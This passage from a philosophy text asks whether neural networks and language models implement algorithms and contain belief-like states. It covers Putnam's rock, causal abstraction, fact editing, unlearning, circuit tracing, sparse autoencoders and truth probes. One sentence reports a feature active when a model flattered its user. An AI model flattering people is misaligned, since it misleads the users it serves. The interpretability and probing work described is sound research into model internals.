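Everything said so far for monkey A's intention also applies to its average firing rates, which are neural properties and are also the same in L1, L2 and L3. Kim could treat the table as evidence about which neural state the intention is. List and Menzies allow that some mental properties may be identifiable with neural ones. If the detailed patterns are interchangeable, some coarse state makes a difference to the reach, but this does not yet show that it does so because it is about fruit on the left.

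Yablo calls Kim's problem the threat from below, and the argument that content is external and so idle the threat from within. He thinks the second threat misuses proportionality. The principle compares a cause only with its own parts and with things it is part of, as redness is part of being scarlet. A belief about water need not have an inner, content-free state as a part in this sense. To exclude the belief, an opponent would have to demand that a cause win the comparison with every rival, and hardly anything could. If each comparison is as likely to go one way as the other, the chance that none of $n$ rivals qualifies is

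$$\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n-1}\right)^n$$

which is 56% for two rivals and 98% for five. Yablo admits that these statistics are crude.

He also gives examples in which content seems to fit the effect better than any inner state does. In one, from W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof, and the brain states that would count as wanting this may have nothing in common that an anatomist could describe. In another, Yablo wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won if the facts about snacks had been different and his beliefs had matched them.

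Quine's cat example shows that we may need to mention the roof to group the cat's brain states, but it doesn't show that the content of those states makes the cat jump. Burge's argument about vision has the same limitation. The game show example is better evidence, but it explains a success, and Shea had already given content a role in explaining successes. Neither example shows that monkey A's arm moves as it does because the monkey's intention is about fruit on the left.

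## When a network really implements a higher-level description

The table for monkey A listed three firing patterns as ways of implementing an intention to reach left. The claim that a brain runs a certain program, or that a language model has a certain belief, also pairs physical states with states in a higher-level description. If we can choose the pairs however we like, we can make such a claim true of almost anything.

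### Rocks and walls

Putnam, who had once compared mental states to the states of a program, argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states and rules for passing from one to the next. Suppose the machine has two states, A and B, and switches between them every minute. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its atoms keep moving and heat and radiation reach it from outside. Call its states in four successive minutes $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$. If A corresponds to "$p_1$ or $p_3$" and B to "$p_2$ or $p_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the machine does. John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was implementing WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has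 the same structure as the program.

*Computation in Context* (2024) discusses the simple mapping account, the view that makes these arguments possible. On this account, a physical system implements a program if we can map its physical states onto the program's states so that its changes mirror the program's steps. If rocks and walls pass this test for every program, we learn nothing about a brain from the fact that it passes too. A functionalist who identifies beliefs with a program's states would then also have to explain why rocks don't have beliefs.

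Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. He argues that to implement a program, a system's physical states must have causal relations that mirror the formal relations among the program's states, including steps the program doesn't take on a given occasion. A calculator that has just added 2 and 3 would also have given the right answer if you had entered 4 and 7. But if the program has an unused rule that takes it from state C to state D, nothing about the rock ensures that it would have gone into D if it had been in C.

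Chalmers also thinks a machine with one undivided state is too simple to model the mind. He prefers machines whose state has several components, like the contents of separate memory locations. To implement one, a system needs a distinct part for each component, and the parts have to affect one another as the components do. Many other philosophers have answered Putnam and Searle by adding conditions to the simple mapping account, and *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen of them.

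The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a different reply. By Putnam's method, even the list of whole numbers implements any program, because we can match 1 to the program's first step, 2 to its second, and so on. But to write down the matches, we have to work out every step of the program ourselves, so the numbers contribute nothing to the computation. This suggests that for any mapping, we should ask how much of the computation is in the system and how much is in the mapping. The same question came up again when researchers began to look for algorithms in trained networks.

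### Matching two causal models

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns Chalmers's idea of mirroring causal structure into a precise condition. It describes both the physical system and the program as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, a range of possible values for each, and a mechanism that sets each variable's value from the values of certain others. In a neural network, the variables are the activations, and the weights are part of the mechanisms. To run the model, we fix the inputs and compute the other variables in order. To intervene on it, we replace a mechanism, usually with a constant. For example, we might hold one activation at 0.5 regardless of the input.

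Let $L$ be a detailed, low-level model, such as a network, and let $H$ be a simpler, high-level one. The two match if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $L_i$ is the network after that intervention. $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ is the list of values that all its variables take when we run it. The map $\tau$ (tau) translates a list of low-level values into high-level ones. The map $\omega$ (omega) translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simpler model, so $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the simpler model after the corresponding change. The equation means we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention, apply it to the simpler model and run that. It has to hold for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

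Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Gate $B_1$ compares the first two inputs, gate $B_2$ compares the last two, and gate $C$ compares the outputs of $B_1$ and $B_2$. Psychologists have given people and animals a similar task, in which they see two pairs of objects and have to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

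The network in their example has four inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Every unit turns negative totals into zero. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

The second computes

$$k_1 = \max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad k_2 = \max(0, h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2), \quad k_3 = h_1 + h_2, \quad k_4 = h_3 + h_4$$

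and the output is

$$y = \max(0, k_1 + k_2 - 0.99k_3 - 0.99k_4)$$

In the translation, $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, and 0 otherwise. $B_2$ depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. $C$ is 1 if $y$ is zero or less, and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer.

Take the input (1, 0, 1, 0). The first hidden layer has the values (1, 0, 1, 0), so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0. The second has the values (0, 0, 1, 1). The output unit's total is −1.98, so $y$ is 0 and $C$ is 1. This is what the circuit gives, because both pairs differ and the relation is therefore the same. (The two weights of 0.99 have to be negative. If they were positive, $y$ would be 1.98 and the network would give the wrong answer.)

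When we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 1), whose last two entries are equal, $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 0. If we put these two values into the first run and leave $h_1$ and $h_2$ unchanged, the first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). The output is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, so $C$ is now 0. The corresponding intervention in the circuit keeps $B_1$ at 0 and sets $B_2$ to 1. The two gates now differ, so the circuit also gives 0. The last row of the table shows the result of also replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from an input whose first two entries are equal.

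| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | $y$ | $C$ from the network | $C$ from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second pair swapped | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pairs swapped | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed match by the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. This test is stricter than checking answers, because a network that had memorised the right answers to all 16 inputs, like Block's machine with its list of conversations, could still fail it.

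Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the same-or-different task had no groups of units that matched the gates. They found the gates only after a rotation, which means describing a layer's activations along a different set of axes. For example, we can record the activations of two units separately or record their sum and difference, which contain the same information. One gate might match the sum and the other the difference, even though neither gate matches a unit. This matters for the argument by Ramsey, Stich and Garon because a network can then have separate high-level variables even if it has no separate unit for any of them.

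Geiger, Harding and Icard call this kind of redescription a translation. They hold that a system implements a program if the program is a simplification of some permitted translation of the system, so whether it does depends on which translations we permit. They describe a second circuit in which one gate, $D_1$, compares the first two inputs, while another, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. $D_1$ has no effect on the answer, and no gate compares the last two inputs. But if we define $B_2$ as 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, we can translate this circuit into the one with three gates. To set $B_1$ to 1 under this translation, we have to hold $D_1$ at 1 and rewire $D_2$ to compare only the last two inputs, so we seem to be building the three-gate circuit rather than finding it.

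### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- Different inputs lead to different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
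- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

Given these assumptions, the network implements every algorithm for its task, as long as the map between the two can be as complex as we like. The proof goes layer by layer and relies on the fact that the input can be recovered exactly from the activations. A complex enough map can therefore pair the activations with whatever values the algorithm's variables would have had for that input. It can also pair each intervention on the algorithm with some setting of the activations that leads to the required answer. Putnam did much the same with the rock, but his mapping did not cover interventions. This map gets every intervention right, at least when the variables are set to values that some input would produce, so it satisfies the sort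 of condition that was meant to exclude the rock.

Sutter and colleagues then tried this on language models from the Pythia family, which had between 31 million and 410 million weights and biases. In one task, the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and it has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. The researchers trained a separate neural network to serve as the map. It reached a perfect score on Pythia models with random weights, which had never been trained and could not do the task.

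The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes the model gives the right answers. A likely explanation is that random weights still preserve information about where each name appeared, and that the map learned to turn this information into activations that produce the right name. If so, we can learn hardly anything about the model from the perfect score, because it mainly reflects what the map learned.

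The complexity of the map required is more informative. The largest Pythia model in the study began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before the model began to learn the task. Much simpler maps reached a perfect score only as training went on, and a linear map came close only once the model was fully trained. Something about the algorithm seems to have become easier to find as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues say they are tempted to conclude that the model stores this information linearly, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity in a map is too much.

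The maps also had limits. A map scored low on names that were not in the map's own training data. In a version of the same-or-different task, one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable number of examples.

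### Too many explanations of one network

Banning complex maps would still leave some networks with more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks and searched exhaustively through the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. A system could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for the first input being 1 without the second and the second being 1 without the first, and accept either.

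The researchers first looked for parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in which every unit acts as a logic gate, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then started from the other direction, with just two algorithms, and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score on interventions, including some for each algorithm.

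As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction stopped at about four functions. In a bigger network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each perform the task.

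These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is, because two parts of a network that differ by a single superfluous connection count as two explanations. But some of the explanations do conflict, for example about whether the network has a state that means "both inputs are on".

Méloux and colleagues ask whether we need a unique explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe a system in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists accept both. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation. This is less satisfying if we want to know whether the network has a certain belief, because the explanations differ on that point. The problem is similar to Dennett's case of Brown and Jones, whose accounts of Ella's beliefs did equally well, except that with a network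 we can already see every part of the mechanism.

### Which mappings to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The usual reason is that the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use any information that a weighted sum reveals. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also uses a linear method, citing the 2025 theorem. But the restriction may be too tight for some systems. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and stored them in a clearly nonlinear way.

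It also turns out to be too loose. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can find variables that a network doesn't use. Suppose that a number $n$ inside a language model makes the next verb singular if it is below zero and plural if it is above. Another number, $g$, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is male and 1 if it is female, but nothing in the model depends on it. For "the man" and "the woman", which are both singular, $n$ is −1. A researcher who doesn't know any of this decides to describe the model by $g$ and $u$, where

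$$u = n + g$$

This linear translation is valid because $n = u - g$. For "the man", $u$ is −2, and for "the woman", it is 0. If the researcher replaces the $u$ for "the man" with the $u$ for "the woman" and leaves $g$ at −1, $n$ becomes 0 − (−1) = 1 and the verb becomes plural. The experiment then seems to show, wrongly, that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

Sutter and colleagues call $u$ a parasite feature because it joins a direction that only distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They found a map that produced this effect of gender on verbs in a real Pythia model. Nobody would have believed that result, but their other example could easily have fooled people. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it has an inner variable for carrying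 the one. If it does, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations had failed to find a carry variable. A slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two dimensions, found one that worked well on sums the map had not been trained on. But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't need the supposed carry variable to add. This is strong evidence but not quite proof, since language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

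A ban on maps that stretch anything would exclude the map from $n$ and $g$ to $u$. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps limited in this way to define representations. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, even pure rotations can produce parasites, so the limit would make false discoveries rarer but wouldn't rule them out.

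Another proposal is to prefer simple explanations. This works well against the rock, whose mapping is as long as the history it describes, and against the untrained language models, which needed a complex mapping. It helps less when the competing explanations are all fairly simple. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation because it involves one more unit.

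Geiger, Harding and Icard put most weight on whether an explanation predicts new cases. Suppose a child does well at the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-gate circuit. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should manage the task with arrows straight away. If she doesn't, we were wrong about what she had learned. They report that finding an algorithm's variables in a language model has similarly helped researchers predict how the model will do on unfamiliar variants, such as a question about prices that switches to Turkish lira. The map that failed with new names would not pass this test.

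Success on new cases is weaker evidence for an explanation when those cases closely resemble the old ones. The false carry variable did well on new sums of the same kind as before, but a different sort of experiment exposed it. An overall score can also hide that an explanation works for some inputs and fails for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a way to find the inputs for which it works completely. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when two models agree under every corresponding intervention, we may not know where in the network each high-level variable is. A convincing claim therefore needs a simple map, correct predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and a loss of performance when the supposed variable is removed.

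Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a system implements a program under any translation at all, because we can always use the translation, in principle, to work out how to control the system. They would therefore not call a claim of implementation false for lacking this evidence, but they think many true claims of implementation explain little. Others would say that the untrained model doesn't implement the algorithm. This disagreement is largely about the word "implement", and both sides can agree about which findings are worth having.

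### What it takes to implement a belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that a network might hide a separate state for each belief. The theorem shows that this concession tells us little, because with a free choice of map we could find such a state for nearly any belief in nearly any network that gives suitable answers. Lewis's argument has the same problem, since if we can always make some state fit a belief's causal role, finding one tells us nothing new about the network.

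"This network implements the belief that Dallas is in Texas" is an incomplete claim. It needs a high-level model that says what the belief does, a restriction on how the network's states may be mapped to the model's, and a range of situations in which the two should match. Folk psychology suggests that the range should be wide, because we expect one belief to combine with many desires. Someone who thinks it will rain may take an umbrella, bring in the washing or decide not to cycle, depending on what she wants. By the same standard, an internal state that stands for Dallas's being in Texas should affect the network's answers about both the state's capital and which governor a resident of Dallas can vote for. A map that researchers found using questions about capitals should also work for the question about governors without further training.

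Beliefs can also be false, and a causal match alone doesn't show when one is. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the three-gate circuit except that, for one pair of different objects, it goes into the state that normally means "same" and gives the wrong answer. To say that it mistook the objects for the same, we have to prefer the three-gate circuit as a description even though it doesn't fit perfectly. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a more complicated circuit with this exception built in would fit perfectly, and under that description the network makes no mistake. They suggest that preferring the simpler description can be justified if it is better at predicting what the network will do, or if the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

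Even a good match leaves part of the content unexplained. $B_2$ means "these two faces have the same expression" only if the inputs it compares already stand for facial expressions. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs have content and ask how the states in between acquire theirs. The match also doesn't show that a state with the right content is a belief. A language model might go into the same state when it answers a question about Dallas, when it continues a story set there, and when it writes a list of statements for a quiz, some of them false. To call the state a belief, we would need to find a difference between cases where the model relies on what the state represents and cases where it only entertains it.

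## Whether trained language models contain separate states with content

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that a network like their Network A contains no separate states with content that could serve as beliefs. Researchers can now look for such states in language models with billions of weights, and can test what they find by altering the model's internal values. Findings about the activations, where passing thoughts would occur, may not hold for the weights, which would have to store any lasting beliefs.

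### Changing one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-J stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. As Chalmers describes the experiment, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and put the original activations back in one place at a time to see which ones restored it. Activations just before the output restored the answer, as expected, but so did some in a middle layer. When the researchers changed that layer's weights to make the model answer "Rome", it also began advising people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

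This looks like changing a single belief, even though the layer's weights store many facts at once. A simplified version of the edit shows how that is possible. Suppose a layer's weights form a table $W$. When the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the layer receives a list of numbers $k$ and produces another list, $Wk$, which leads to "Paris". If $v$ is a list that leads to "Rome", we can replace $W$ with

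$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k \cdot k}$$

where $(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$ is the table we get by multiplying each number in $v - Wk$ by each number in $k$. The new weights turn $k$ into $v$, as we wanted. For any other input $m$, the output changes by

$$W'm - Wm = \frac{k \cdot m}{k \cdot k}\,(v - Wk)$$

The edit may alter every weight in the layer, but it doesn't change the output for an input $m$ whose overlap with $k$, $k \cdot m$, is zero. If $k$ is (1, 0) and the input for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, so the Louvre's output shifts by 60% of the change we made for the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues used a more careful version that disturbs common inputs less. The example supports Haybron's point that separateness depends on how much stored items overlap, not on how widely each one is spread.

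However, the edited "belief" is fragile. Chalmers reports that the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", and that such methods seem to treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally say both where the tower is and which tower is in Rome. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen and colleagues tested whether edits also changed related facts. For example, changing who a person's father is should also change who the person's siblings are. Editing methods often failed to make such changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, although this changes only the model's activations and not its weights.

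An edit can also succeed without changing the place where the old fact was stored. Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that Meng's tracing method barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. Tracing restores activations, so it shows where information about the tower passes through the network on one occasion. Editing changes weights, and changing them at any of several points may be enough to change the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that researchers found and replaced the old belief, because they may have added an exception that overrides it.

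Later work has made editing look less reliable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues report that success rates fell from about 96% to under 40% in more realistic tests. One reason was that earlier tests had given the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so an early mistake couldn't cause later ones.

Removing facts has turned out to be hard too. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned. The models then recovered most of their accuracy on the other facts, though the retraining gave no clue to them. Unlearning had apparently hidden the facts without erasing them, and hidden many of them by a shared change. We wouldn't expect the same of a person who had forgotten both where his keys were and his sister's birthday, since telling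 him about the keys wouldn't normally bring back the birthday.

Editing therefore provides some evidence that the weights contain separate states, because researchers can change one answer and several of its consequences while leaving most of the model's other answers alone. It doesn't show that the model stores each fact as a separate item. It is also weak evidence that the states have content, since researchers count an edit as successful if the model produces the right words.

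### Tracing an answer

In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Inspector Clouseau has two grounds for suspecting the butler. They thought that if his memory worked like Network A, there would be no fact about which one he used. Lindsey and colleagues asked a similar question about the Dallas prompt, which was whether the model first identified the U.S. state or had memorised the answer.

The researchers used the method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which relies on the substitute they had trained for part of the model. The substitute has features in place of the layers that process information at each token, and it copies the original model's attention patterns for the prompt. Where it failed to reproduce the original activations, the researchers added a correction that they couldn't interpret. They then drew a graph of which features strengthened which others. Because the graph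 describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they tested it by altering activations in the model itself.

When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and recorded which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Activating features for places that aren't US states sometimes also redirected the answer, but those features had to be activated more strongly.

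The model therefore did go by way of Texas, but it also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that such parallel routes are normal. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reached "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general route, triggered by the word "sport", that favoured the names of sports. If Clouseau's mind worked like this, he might have used both of his beliefs, one more than the other. It would then be harder to say which belief led him to act, but the question would still make sense.

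These experiments support the view that a model's activations contain separate states, which weakens the argument about Clouseau. Ramsey and colleagues had said that the same weights underlie all of a network's dispositions, so one disposition can't act while another stays idle. But shared weights can produce different activations on different occasions. If reasoning from the train produces one intermediate state and reasoning from the hotel produces another, a record of the activations can show which reasoning took place, even if the same weights store both facts. The record can't identify the stored belief that Dallas is in Texas, because the model computes the Texas features when a prompt requires them, and the weights that produce them may have many other functions.

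Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Even in those, they think they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The way they intervened also guaranteed some of the effects they measured on other features. They put most weight on changes in the model's final answer, such as from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

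### A state that the model has but doesn't use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler way to find such intermediate states. Suppose we nudge an activation in a middle layer of a model and measure how the activations in the last layer change, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging the results over many texts gives

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

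where $h_{\ell,\,t}$ stands for the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$. The table $J_\ell$, which the researchers computed from a thousand texts, shows how each activation in the layer tends to affect each activation at the end. Together with the weights that score possible next words, it gives every word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the middle layer. Activity along the "spider" direction tends to make the model more likely to produce the word "spider" at some point, whether or not it is about to do so now. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of it on an open model.

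Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. Swapping the amounts of activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, with everything else left alone, changed the answer to "6". On fifty questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

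Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model worked out the animal before the number. If the "ant" direction simply included a bit of "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The triviality theorem, that a complex enough map can find any algorithm in a network, is also less of a concern for the lens, because the lens is a fixed linear map and nobody trained it to make these exchanges succeed.

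An experiment with foreign-language passages comes closest to what Ramsey and colleagues wanted. The model read a passage in Spanish that never said which language it was in, and the lens found "Spanish" in its activations. The researchers replaced this with "French" and tried several tasks:

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
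| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the country's currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it had a French sentence added) | yes | yes |

The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the activations about as often in every kind of task, but it affected the answer in only some of them. So a language model can have a state without using it on a particular occasion, and researchers can tell when this happens. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues could point to this in semantic networks, but not in Network A.

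The same experiment makes it harder to call this state a belief. If you became convinced that a Spanish passage was in French, you would probably try to continue it in French. The model continued in Spanish, so it must also have had information about the language somewhere else, and no single state did everything we expect the belief to do. But the difference from people may be smaller than it looks. We also rely heavily on sub-personal processing when we speak, and a speaker who misnames a verb's tense can still use the verb correctly.

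The researchers also tested whether the same exchange works for different questions. They exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange made the predicted answer rank first in 76, or in 101 when they doubled the exchange's strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. Most failures came when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may have been using another state that the lens missed.

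Ramsey and colleagues could still reply that beliefs last longer than activations, but on this evidence a distributed network can have separate occurrent thoughts. An eliminativist could make the weaker claim that a science of networks does not need folk psychology as a theory, though people in other fields, such as history and literature, can still use it as a rule of thumb. Even this claim requires showing that the theory of networks does not need states like "Spanish", and the researchers needed that state to predict the results in the table.

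### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more concepts than it has units because each concept can have its own direction in the activations instead of its own unit. This is superposition again, but here the concepts share activations instead of weights. A layer with only two units, for example, can hold three concepts along the directions

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

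To measure how active a concept is, we multiply the activations by its direction, add up the results, and set any negative total to zero. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the totals are 1, −½ and −½. The last two become zero, which correctly leaves only the first concept active. If the first and second are both present, the activations are (½, √3/2), and we measure each at only half strength. The arrangement works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Separateness in such a network is a matter of degree, and looking at one unit at a time would not reveal it.

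A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

where $b$ is a constant list, each $d$ is the direction of a feature and each $f$ is how active that feature is. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing $x$ accurately while keeping nearly all the $f$'s at zero. Chalmers describes the results of Templeton and colleagues' *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied this method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. Just under half of them seemed to have an interpretation, although it was Claude that did the interpreting. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the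 model kept talking about the bridge.

The feature also responded to other bridges, so "Golden Gate Bridge" may be too precise a label. The separateness of the features is also partly a product of the method. A sparse autoencoder always splits activations into separate parts because it is trained to, and where it splits them depends partly on its size. One found features for just over half of London's boroughs, and Chalmers thinks a larger one might find more. The effects of amplifying the bridge feature are better evidence that it is a separate state.

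A feature's label also doesn't always describe its content. Another feature was active when the model flattered the user, but Chalmers points out that you can flatter somebody without having the concept of flattery. The feature might mark a tendency in the model's behaviour, much as a blush can indicate embarrassment without being a thought about it.

### What makes an activation a representation

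Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposed ways to test for content. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate her criteria with grammatical number. A model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is", and it might do so by representing the subject as plural.

The state must carry information about what it represents. To check this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations and predicts whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, you might work out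 from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

The model must therefore also use the information. Lasri and colleagues (2022) removed information about grammatical number from a model's activations and found that it became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Finally, it must be possible for a representation to be wrong. Suppose the model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and continues with "is". If the probe finds "singular" in its activations, and changing this to "plural" makes the model produce "are", that is good evidence that the state misrepresented the subject and caused the mistake.

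The Texas features clearly meet the test of use, and they are active in texts about Texas. To test for misrepresentation, researchers could look for questions about a city in Oklahoma that the model answers with "Austin", then check whether the Texas features are active and whether suppressing them corrects the answer. If both were true, that would be much better evidence of content than the label "Texas".

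Even a state that passes all these tests might be about the word "Texas" and not the place. Millière and Buckner think settling this requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do, and many such theories appeal to a history of selection. A model trained only to predict the next word may have been selected only for keeping track of words. Mollo and Millière (2025) reply that later training also matters. Companies adjust models to give answers that people rate highly, and people prefer true answers, so this stage may select states for keeping track of places too.

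Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident that the activations of language models represent the world. They argue that language models meet the conditions of each of the main theories of representation, because the models' states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection. But they think it is an open question whether the models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. Most of this evidence is about activations, so a language model could have representations with content and still lack anything like a person's lasting beliefs.

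### Probes for truth

Some researchers have tried to find out what a model believes by training probes to tell true statements from false ones. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on the negations of the statements they had learned from. The probes did worse than chance. That is a stranger result than simply failing, but it is easy to explain. Imagine a probe that has learned to detect whether a city and a country go together:

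| Statement | Correct answer | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | true |
| Paris is in Japan | false | false |
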